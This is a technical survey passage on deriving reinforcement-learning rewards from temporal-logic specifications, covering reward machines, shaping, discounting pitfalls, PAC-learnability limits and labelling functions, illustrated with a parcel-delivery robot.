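CRM saves environment steps but needs more computation, since every real step triggers one update per machine state. This trade-off is good for a physical robot but less clearly so for a fast simulator. Alechina and Logan advise that ordinary learning on the product MDP is often enough for simple tasks, and that counterfactual updates are worthwhile for tasks with many parts.

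### Potential-based shaping

Even with counterfactual updates, the parcel machine gives no reward until delivery. A bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up would give earlier feedback, but a robot that could put the parcel down again might repeatedly pick it up and put it down to collect the bonus.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds to every reward

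γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. For the parcel machine, we use γ = 0.9 and a potential that depends only on the machine state. The potential is 0.81 in start, 0.9 in carrying, and 0 in delivered and failed. "Waiting" below means any step that doesn't change the machine state, including a useful step down the corridor.

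| Step | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.081 |
| Collecting the parcel | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0 |
| Waiting while carrying | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Delivering | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Entering the lab while carrying | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |

The learner now gets feedback at once. Collecting the parcel is better than waiting, and entering the lab is much worse than either.

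The best policy stays the same because the added rewards cancel out over a run. At each step the learner gains γΦ of the state it enters, and at the following step, after discounting, it loses exactly that amount again. Only the first and last terms survive:

shaped return = original return − Φ(start) + γᵀΦ(end)

Here T is the number of steps. Since Φ(end) is 0, shaping lowers the return of every completed run by 0.81. In the example trace the shaped rewards are −0.081, 0, −0.09 and 0.1. Their discounted sum is −0.081 + 0 − 0.0729 + 0.0729 = −0.081, which is the original 0.729 minus 0.81. A robot that never delivers gets −0.81 in the long run, the same as one that enters the lab. Both got 0 before shaping. If the robot could put the parcel down and return the machine to start, that step would earn a reward of −0.171, and picking the parcel up and then dropping it would score the same as waiting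 for two steps.

This works only if the terminal potentials are equal. If the delivered state had a potential of 1 and the failed state a potential of 0, the shift would differ between successful and failed runs, which would change the task.

Camacho and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label. They calculate the value of each machine state and use its negative as the potential. For the parcel machine this gives −0.9 in start and −1 in carrying. Waiting then earns 0.09 per step in start and 0.1 in carrying, and delivery earns 2. Every return rises by 0.9, so the best policy is again unchanged, but the immediate rewards can look odd. For example, entering the lab while carrying earns 1. In their coffee example, the agent likewise gets a positive reward for stepping on a fragile decoration, which ends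 the episode.

In their experiments, this shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but did not help in a third domain, where the agent used a neural network and steered among moving balls. Toro Icarte and colleagues later found the same pattern, and shaping made every method worse with several ball tasks at once. The proof guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but it doesn't cover how fast a learner finds that policy. These potentials also don't depend on the robot's position, so they don't indicate which way the mail room is.

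### Tasks that never end

A patrol robot might have to keep visiting the mail room and the desk forever while staying out of the lab. An ordinary finite automaton decides whether to accept a run after its last label, so it can't be used for a task that never ends. Researchers instead use a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. The automaton can enter an accepting state each time the robot completes a round.

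Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every LTL formula. They can't express F G home, "from some point on, stay at home for good", because the past alone doesn't determine whether the robot will ever leave again. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this limitation by allowing a guess. It has a first part without accepting states and a deterministic second part that contains all of them, and the guess is when to jump from the first to the second. In the product MDP the jump becomes an extra action, so the learner decides when to take it. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that guesses wrong can't undo the jump, but it can choose better in the next episode. The approach is still in use, for instance in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies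 with Guarantees* (2026).

The obvious reward, 1 for each visit to an accepting state, can favour the wrong policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a steady policy, which always makes an accepting transition every ten steps, with a gamble that has a 50% chance of making one at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. The gamble earns more reward, averaging 0.5 accepting transitions per step against 0.1, even though it satisfies the formula only half the time and the steady policy always does.

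Hahn and colleagues solve this by adding a final state that gives the only reward. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability, 1 − ζ. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually reaches the final state, however rare those transitions are, while a run with only a few probably doesn't. As ζ approaches 1, the probability of reaching the final state approaches the probability of satisfying the formula.

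Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar effect with two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In all other states, the agent earns 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is much closer to 1. Time spent between accepting states therefore barely reduces the return. They prove that the expected return of a policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as γ approaches 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0.

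Their settings, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, give the right order for Hahn and colleagues' two policies, counting from an accepting visit:

| Score | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting visits per step | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reward 0.01 per visit, one discount of 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| True probability of satisfying the formula | 1 | 0.50 |

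Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 squares where a robot slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. It had to reach one of the safe squares and stay there without touching an unsafe one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk of touching an unsafe square, and the trained robot took a longer route with no such risk. The automaton had 4 states, so the product MDP had 80. In another task, a robot had to check on a baby, return to its charger and alert an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for that task had 47 states, and the product MDP had 940.

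Learning was slow for such small problems. Training took 10 million steps on the first task (100,000 episodes of 100 steps) and up to ten times as many on the second. With discounts so close to 1, the value estimates for earlier states are slow to reflect later rewards. The discount threshold above which the best policy is certain to be right also depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) instead trains on the average reward per step, without a discount.

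### Rewards for how well a run satisfies the formula

All the rewards so far depend on propositions that are either true or false, so a robot that stops one step short of the desk gets no more credit than one that never left its charger. The robustness score from signal temporal logic is finer, because its sign shows whether a run satisfies the formula and its size shows by how much the run satisfies or violates it.

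The software computes robustness starting with the innermost parts of the formula. For "more than 1 metre from a person", the robustness at each step is the distance in metres minus 1. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from a person, and its distances over three steps are 3, 1.5 and 2 metres. The robustness values at those steps are 2, 0.5 and 1, so the robustness of the whole requirement is the minimum, 0.5.

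This number is a poor learning signal. If the robot increases the third distance from 2 to 2.5 metres, the score remains 0.5, because only the worst moment counts. Similarly, when a formula joins several requirements with "and", only the one with the smallest margin determines the score, so progress on the others doesn't change it. Researchers call this shadowing. The minimum also changes abruptly when a different moment becomes the worst one, and many formulas have no final score until the run is over.

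*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) deals with the delay by rewarding the agent at every step. Each proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so "at the desk" might be 0.7 when the robot is close. A monitor stores running minimums and maximums and gives the agent the formula's current score as its reward. One of the paper's examples, ¬a U (a ∧ F b), is close to the parcel formula. If the agent breaks a safety requirement, the monitor blocks all positive rewards for the rest of the run. The monitor's size grows only linearly with the formula, which avoids the double-exponential worst case.

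They compared these graded rewards with true-or-false ones in 12 simulated environments and measured how much of the task agents completed, averaged over training. Graded rewards did better in 11. The largest gain was on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Agents completed 95% of that task with graded rewards and 5% with true-or-false ones. Hand-written rewards did better than graded ones in 9 of the 12 environments, and some of the hand-written rewards use information that was unavailable to the monitors. A distance score can mislead the agent in small mazes, since the direct line to the goal may run through a wall. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) similarly adds numerical feedback to reward machines.

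Adalat and Belardinelli keep the minimum, so shadowing remains. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, replace it. For n margins that add up to S, with a gap δ between the largest and smallest, their score is

(S − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

The function erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and μ is 0.3 in their experiments. The score lies between the minimum and the average, and a wide gap between the two lowers it. For distances of 3, 1.5 and 2 metres, the score is about 0.93, and it rises to 1.10 when the third distance increases to 2.5 metres.

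The smoother score is less faithful to the rule. If the distances are 3, 0.8 and 2 metres, the robot has come too close, and ordinary robustness is −0.2, but Singh and Saha's score is about 0.46. A robot that stays at 1.2 metres throughout obeys the rule and gets only 0.2. Singh and Saha accept that a violation can score above zero, arguing that a reward only has to steer learning towards good behaviour, but in this example the run that breaks the rule gets the higher reward.

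They trained six simulated robots for a million steps each to move forward without falling or bending too far, then tested each trained controller 100 times. The margin in the table is the ordinary robustness, averaged over the run.

| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, smoothed | Margin, minimum | Margin, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 541.9 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
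| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Robots trained on the smoothed reward went much farther, and those with a safety requirement met it in at least 99 of 100 tests. But except on HalfCheetah, which had no safety requirement, the smoothed reward hardly improved the margin by which the robots satisfied the formula, and on Walker it reduced that margin. The formulas only set a minimum speed, so most of the extra distance was something the researchers wanted but had not specified. The clearest example is Swimmer, which satisfied its formula comfortably while drifting backwards when it was trained on the minimum instead of the smoothed reward. Its formula required a forward speed above 0.1 at some moment in every 15 steps, which a robot can achieve by rocking back and forth.

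Averaging also lets a robot make up for poor safety with speed. HPRS, Berducci and colleagues' method for deriving robot rewards from task requirements, prevents this by ranking safety first, then reaching the target, then comfort. It multiplies the score for each requirement by the scores of those ranked above it, so comfort adds nothing to the total while the robot is unsafe. HPRS then uses the total as a potential, which gives the robot feedback at every step without changing which policy is best under the original reward.

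## What a reward derived from logic can and cannot guarantee

The designer wants the policy most likely to satisfy the parcel formula, but the learner maximises its average return. Even with a reward of 1 for a correct delivery and 0 for anything else, which seems to copy the formula exactly, the best policy for one objective can be poor for the other.

Maximizing the average return also maximizes the probability of meeting the formula if runs end and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). Each run then returns 1 if it meets the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the average return is the probability of success. The two goals also agree with discounting if the environment involves no chance, because a successful run always earns more than a failed one. They can conflict when rewards are discounted and the environment involves chance.

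### How discounting can pick the worse route

Suppose the robot already holds the parcel and has two ways to get it to the desk. It can push the parcel through a hatch, which works in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys the parcel. Or it can walk around, which takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. The walk is more likely to satisfy the formula, but a delivery at step k earns only γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, the hatch therefore has the higher expected return, at 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 compared with 0.9 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07 for the walk.

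| Discount factor | Hatch | Walk of 50 steps | Walk of 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.995 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.9995 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| True probability of success | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 50-step walk has the higher discounted value only if 0.9γ⁵⁰ is greater than 0.6γ, which requires γ above about 0.992. For a 500-step walk, γ has to exceed about 0.9992. The threshold gets closer to 1 as the delay grows, so a designer who doesn't know the delay can't choose a safe γ in advance.

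Discounting has the same effect as a random deadline that arrives with probability 1 − γ at every step, because the chance that it hasn't arrived after k steps is γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, the deadline arrives after 20 steps on average, and a robot trained on the discounted reward maximises its chance of finishing the task before the deadline. Potential-based shaping can't remove the deadline's effect, because it preserves the best policy under the discounted reward.

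### Why a cleverer reward doesn't help

Alur and colleagues asked whether some other reward could avoid the problem. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable procedure that produces a reward from the states, actions, starting state, labelling function and formula. The procedure can't use the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under the reward must also maximize the probability of satisfying the formula.

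There is provably no such translation from LTL to discounted rewards, even for "eventually reach the goal" and even if the reward may depend on the whole history of the run.

The proof works by changing the environment after someone has proposed a reward. Suppose the robot can use the hatch or wait at a locked door:

1. In the first environment the hatch always works and the door never opens. The proposed reward must therefore give the hatch a higher return, by some margin.
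2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which nothing that happens can change the return by more than half of that margin.
3. In the second environment the door is certain to open eventually, but almost never before step t. The hatch now fails once in a while.
4. Waiting is now the better policy, since it succeeds with probability 1. But its return has barely moved, so the hatch still has the higher return.

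The methods of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. are consistent with this theorem because the parameter settings that make them correct depend on the unknown probabilities.

LTL is also very sensitive to small errors in a model of the environment. Suppose a robot must stay out of the lab forever and can park in one of two places. The first is perfectly safe, but in the second the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of rolling into the lab at each step. Over an endless run, it is certain to end up there. An error of one millionth in an estimated probability can therefore lead to choosing a policy that always fails over one that always succeeds. The same error changes discounted returns only slightly. Alur and colleagues used this mismatch to prove that no step-by-step translation of safety formulas into discounted rewards guarantees that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Such a guarantee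 matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

### Learning with a guarantee

A designer might look for an algorithm that learns directly from the formula instead of from a reward. The usual standard for such an algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of returning a policy whose success probability is at most 10 percentage points below the best.

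The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know and so couldn't use to decide when to stop. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determined which LTL formulas can have one. They used a hierarchy that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published in 1987:

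| Class | What its formulas describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | A fixed number of steps settles the matter | Reach the desk within 200 steps |
| Guarantee | Something happens eventually | F desk |
| Safety | Something holds at every step | G ¬lab |
| Obligation | Combinations of guarantee and safety | F desk ∧ G ¬lab |
| Recurrence | Something happens infinitely often | G F mailroom |
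| Persistence | Something holds from some point on | F G home |
| Reactivity | Combinations of recurrence and persistence | G F mailroom ∧ F G ¬lab |

Only finitary formulas are PAC-learnable. Without a deadline, the parcel formula is in the guarantee class, because a finite run can show that the robot has delivered the parcel but not that it never will. Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas have no PAC algorithm and noted that the proof extends to reaching a goal.

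Yang and colleagues argue from two environments that are hard to tell apart. For example, a robot might face two buttons. Each press of the good button has a 0.001 probability of opening the way to the desk, and each press of the bad button has the same probability of dropping the robot into a pit with no exit. Otherwise nothing happens. The good button is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. Once the robot knows which button is good, the best policy is simply to keep pressing it, which reaches the desk with probability 1.

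After 100 presses, the chance of having seen either event is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. In the remaining 90% of cases, the data are the same in both environments, so the algorithm has to guess, and no guess is good in both. Its chance of returning a good policy is therefore at most about 55% in at least one of them. For 90% confidence, the algorithm needs at least log(0.2)/log(0.999), or about 1,600 samples. If the probability per press is one in a million, it needs about 1.6 million. Since this probability can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

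To extend this to all other non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues showed that each has an endless run whose verdict never becomes final. For "eventually reach the desk", a robot that wanders forever without reaching the desk fails, but at any point it could still succeed by going there. They built the two environments around such a run, with one rare event that permanently settles the verdict and another that settles it the opposite way.

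They also tested existing algorithms, including that of Bozkurt and colleagues, on the two-button problem. As the probability of the rare event fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more samples to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten.

### Deadlines and known probabilities

The theorem covers every possible environment and formulas without a deadline, so a designer can regain a guarantee by restricting either.

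A deadline helps because events too rare to show up in the data are usually also too rare to matter before time runs out. Suppose the two-button robot has 200 steps. If the event has a probability of 0.001 per press, the best policy reaches the desk about 18% of the time, so choosing the wrong button matters. If the probability is one in a million, the best policy succeeds only 0.02% of the time, and a wrong guess makes almost no difference. However, adding a deadline changes the requirement, and deadlines are awkward to write in plain LTL, where "stay out of the lab for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 terms. Yang and colleagues point to specification languages that express such limits more compactly.

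Another option is to know a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the chance of missing a given one in 5,000 tries is below 1%. An algorithm can then treat a transition it hasn't seen as impossible, with a known risk of error.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, worked out almost exactly how much data such knowledge saves. They assume a simulator that the algorithm can start in any state. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an algorithm needs B/ε² samples per state-action pair to learn to reach a goal, where B bounds the average time before a run settles into states that it will keep revisiting. If the agent must visit the goal infinitely often, the algorithm needs 1/p + B/ε² samples per pair, where p is a lower bound on certain transition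 probabilities.

With B = 100 and ε = 0.05, B/ε² is 40,000 samples per state-action pair. An office with 400 product states and four actions has 1,600 pairs, so it needs 64 million samples. The two-button problem is still not easy under this formula, because the robot waits an average of 1,000 presses before anything happens, which makes B 1,000.

Wagner and colleagues also proved that the 1/p term is unavoidable. Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a room whose door opens either once in a million tries or never. If the door can open, persistent trying will get the robot through each time, but if it can't, waiting there is useless. The robot needs about a million tries to distinguish the two cases, even if everything else in the building is quick to learn.

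When no lower bound on the transition probabilities is known, an algorithm can guess one and keep lowering it. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, run such an algorithm in stages, where stage k assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ and uses the same value for ε and δ. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm returns only optimal policies after some finite stage. That stage depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap between the best policy and the next best, neither of which the user knows.

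For an environment with ten states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the general worst-case formula guarantees only that the gap is at least about 10⁻⁵⁸, which corresponds to stage 193. In practice the gap is usually much larger. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. But on the one benchmark described in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so a user would have had a good policy long before having proof that it was good.

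### Objectives that fade with time

Some researchers change the meaning of the formula instead. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random time limit. "Eventually reach the desk" then means "reach the desk before a random deadline". This works much like the discounted reward for the hatch and the walk.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, found a general condition for PAC-learnability that covers such objectives. An objective assigns a score to every endless run. It is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is some H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples. If a program can also compute the score to any desired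 accuracy, the learning algorithm is computable.

LTL's "eventually" fails the condition because two runs can be identical for a million steps before one reaches the desk and scores 1, while the other never does and scores 0. Under a discounted delivery reward, anything that happens after step H changes the score by at most γᴴ. Keeping that change within 0.01 takes an H of about 90 steps when γ = 0.95 and about 5,750 steps when γ = 0.9992.

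The condition covers discounted reward machines, geometric LTL, and the two-discount rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues at any fixed setting. But the guarantee applies to the discounted objective, not to the original formula. With γ = 0.95, for example, a PAC algorithm will reliably learn to push the parcel through the hatch.

"Learnable" here also means only that a finite number of samples is enough. The general proof treats every possible history of H steps as a separate state. With 100 squares, four actions and 90 steps, there can be up to 400⁹⁰ histories, or about 10²³⁴. Algorithms that use the structure of a particular objective can need far fewer samples.

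### Average rewards and what they cost

If rewards aren't discounted, a late success counts as much as an early one. Suppose the robot receives 1 at every step after it has delivered the parcel, and the learner maximises the long-run average reward per step. That average is 1 whether the robot delivers at step 1 or step 500, and 0 if it never delivers, so the expected average equals the probability of delivery. Alur and colleagues showed that using average reward gives an optimality-preserving translation for reaching a goal and for safety.

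Repeated goals such as G F mailroom are harder, because a reward for each visit can favour a policy that visits often but might fail over one that is certain to keep visiting, as in Hahn and colleagues' gamble example. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only propositions works for this formula in every environment. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could work.

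*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to construct such a reward for any LTL formula. Its reward machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as the propositions, and it records every transition seen so far. From this record it identifies groups of states in which the agent could apparently stay forever while satisfying the formula. It assigns one action to each state in such a group and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent keeps to these actions. If the agent deviates, the reward stops until the agent discovers a new transition. In the long run, an agent can average a reward of 1 per step only by settling into behaviour that actually satisfies the formula.

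The translation also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, but it has costs:

- The machine can be exponentially large, because it needs a different state for each set of transitions it might have seen. With 100 possible transitions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, or about 10³⁰. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, a machine about as small as the formula's automaton is enough.
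- The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the agent must observe the state fully.
- The learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with γ moving towards 1. With probability 1 it eventually settles on optimal policies, but nobody can say after how many samples.

The last drawback follows from the PAC theorem, so a better algorithm can't remove it without further assumptions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* avoids the series of discounted problems, and the need to reset the environment, for a narrower class of formulas called absolute liveness specifications. These remain satisfied if any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start. "Keep returning to the mail room" qualifies, but the parcel formula doesn't, because an early visit to the lab would violate it.

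### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Some tasks, like the parcel delivery, need memory that a Markov reward lacks, even when every transition probability is known. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits both end up driving on the same road forever, so any Markov reward gives them the same long-run average. A reward machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) can distinguish them.

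David Abel and colleagues studied this limit for discounted rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose a robot regularly drives through two corridors and may keep left or right, as long as it does the same in both. If a Markov reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then either side is optimal in each corridor. "Left in one, right in the other" is then optimal too, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. The reward can express the rule if the state includes the side that the robot chose first.

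Adding memory, as the product MDP does, solves this problem but not the one that discounting causes: the hatch can still beat the walk.

### Training with a time limit

The theory is much less discouraging when there is a time limit, as there is in most training runs. If the designer states the requirement as "deliver within 200 steps" and gives a reward of 1 on success without discounting, the expected return is exactly the probability of meeting the requirement, and PAC algorithms exist. The agent should observe how much time is left because the best action can depend on it, as when only ten steps remain and the hatch may be the only option.

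Many standard algorithms use a discount factor anyway. With a limit of H steps, every success earns between γᴴ and 1. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore has a success probability of at least γᴴ times the best possible. This worst-case floor is easy to calculate before training:

| Discount factor | Limit of 200 steps | Limit of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | less than 0.01% |
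| 0.999 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 90% |

To lose at most 1% of the best success probability, the designer can set 1 − γ to 0.01/H, which gives γ = 0.99995 for H = 200 steps. The common choice of 0.99 offers little protection against this loss unless episodes are short or all good routes take about the same time. A higher γ slows learning, as it did in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments.

The floor assumes that training finds the best policy for the discounted reward, which neural-network methods don't guarantee. It also applies only up to the time limit. A robot with a 1-in-10,000 chance per step of entering the lab has a 98% chance of staying out for a 200-step episode, but only a 14% chance of staying out for 20,000 steps. If the robot will run for longer than its training episodes, the designer needs to base the acceptable risk per step on the full time it will be in use. A patrol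 task needs a similar change, from "keep returning to the mail room", which means little in a 200-step episode, to "visit the mail room at least once every 50 steps".

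## Linking the formula's symbols to what the agent observes

A reward machine depends on its labelling function, which determines whether propositions such as "the robot holds the parcel" are true from camera images, sensor readings or a simulator's internal variables. If the labels are wrong, even a correct formula can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if the function labels a grey bin in the camera image as a parcel in the gripper, the robot can drive to the desk empty-handed and collect the full reward.

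### How small error rates add up

Suppose the software reports "holds the parcel" on 2% of the steps when the gripper is empty. The chance of at least one false report in 50 such steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A single false report moves the parcel machine from start to carrying, and no transition leads back. To keep the chance of a false report below 1% over 50 steps, the designer needs a false-positive rate of about 0.02% per step.

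Missed detections do less harm when the condition lasts. If the robot carries the parcel for 20 steps and the software fails to detect this on one step in ten, the machine usually changes state on time or a step late. But if an event lasts only one step, such as a button press, and the software misses it, the machine never registers it.

The 64% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that repeated queries of one model give correlated errors. If a bin looks like a parcel from one spot, it will probably look like a parcel at every step the robot spends there. A robot that rarely passes the spot may see far fewer false reports than the 64% figure suggests. Training can reverse this, because a robot that was once rewarded after visiting the spot has a reason to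 go back.

Even an accurate detector is unreliable for rare events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office grid with 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The detector is right 99% of the time whether or not a coffee machine is present, but when it reports one, the probability that one is there is only 65%. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, it would give 198 correct reports and 106 false ones. For a place that occupies a single square, fewer than half the reports would be correct.

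Rewriting the specification can't always correct for bad labels. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), an inaccurate labelling function gives two successive steps the same label, although only the second should earn a reward. No reward machine using those labels can reproduce the true reward. Similarly, if the robot's camera can't distinguish the parcel from other boxes, no formula over its output can specify the right one.

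### Four ways to build a labelling function

| Method | What a person supplies | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | A test for each proposition | It needs variables that a simulator has and a camera image lacks |
| Code written by a language model | A description of the task and the available variables | It needs the same variables, and the model may guess at details |
| Classifier trained on labelled runs | Recordings with the correct propositions at each step | It can fail in situations missing from the recordings |
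| Vision-language model | A question in words for each proposition | It can misjudge details that are hard to see |

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep-learning methods based on formal languages use hand-written code to decide whether a symbol is true, with tests that read the simulator's state. In a simulator, a test such as "the parcel is within 2 centimetres of the gripper" is almost free of error, which is why so much work on reward machines could ignore the problem of linking symbols to observations. A physical robot first has to estimate where the parcel is.

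### Code written by a language model

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) automate the programming in *ARM-FM*. A generator model, GPT-4o in most of their experiments, writes a reward machine from a task description and a picture of the environment. A critic model checks the draft for missing cases, exploitable rewards and formatting errors, and the generator revises it over several rounds. The two models then produce the labelling code in the same way, as one short Python function per event.

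The generator also produces a sentence, such as "Pick up a blue key", for each machine state. Software turns the sentence into a vector, which the policy receives along with its observation. The vector identifies the active subgoal and lets the policy reuse skills when a similar sentence appears in another task.

In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a green square. The generated machine gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the open door and 1 for the square, and it deducts 0.2 if the agent loses the key. The function for "has the key" looks up which object the simulator lists as carried.

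With these rewards, the agent beat every alternative on DoorKey. On three longer MiniGrid tasks it earned nearly the maximum reward, while a standard learner, the same learner with a curiosity bonus and a language model acting directly all made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, the agent learned within 10 million training steps to consistently gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The same algorithm without the machine made very little progress. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the generated rewards gave higher success rates than the sparse reward on most tasks.

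The agent had an advantage in these comparisons that a physical robot would lack, because its labelling code read the simulator's internal state. People also helped with some of the machines. One machine, for a MiniGrid task, had no transition for the agent dropping the key, so a person asked for one. For KeyCorridor, one of the three longer tasks, a person suggested extra rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms. In Meta-World, the first reward values led the robot to grasp the object and then leave it where it was, so a person rescaled them.

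Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested generation on 1,000 tasks from another grid-world collection, XLand-MiniGrid. Open models of different sizes wrote the machines, labelling code and sentences without human help. Larger models were more reliable, and Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct labelling code. However, another language model, Qwen3-30B, graded the outputs. It belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators, and it could have missed errors that appear when the code runs because it only read the code.

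The published code contains errors of this sort. For a task with two locked doors, the function for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, which a code comment calls an example check. If the goal room were elsewhere, an agent in those columns would be wrongly recorded as having entered it. The machine would then move to its final state and give a reward of 0.3, and the agent could no longer earn the machine's reward of 1 for picking up the ball. The agent also receives the environment's own reward for success, which limits the effect of the error.

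The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to transitions that don't exist, so a program that followed it literally would reward the agent only for wood. But the agent learned the whole sequence, so the software presumably matched rewards to events in some other way.

### A classifier trained on labelled runs

When no simulator variables are available, a designer can train a classifier on examples. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* trains one classifier per environment, then reuses it for any reward machine over the same propositions. In a grid world of coloured circles and triangles, the classifier learned from 5,000 runs of 100 random steps each. For a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers steered the robot by hand through 350 runs. They labelled every step with the correct propositions.

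The sparse reward was too hard to learn from on the robot, so Li and colleagues also trained networks to estimate how close the agent is to making each proposition true or false. For conditions such as "red and triangle", the software combines the estimates by taking minimums and maximums, as robustness scores do. It then uses the results as potentials for reward shaping. They left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because this worked much better, although it gave up some of the theoretical guarantees.

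The agent then trained on its own predicted rewards, and the researchers scored it with the true labels. In the grid world, it completed 100% of runs on a task with three goals in a fixed order and averaged a return of 0.94 out of 1 on a task with six objects and several ordering rules. On the robot, it learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recorded run involved deliberately handling more than one. It was less reliable (0.61 out of 1) at finding and lifting the green box, which might be in a closed drawer. Without the progress estimates, the agent scored zero on all the robot tasks. Training took between 2.5 million and 20 million steps per task.

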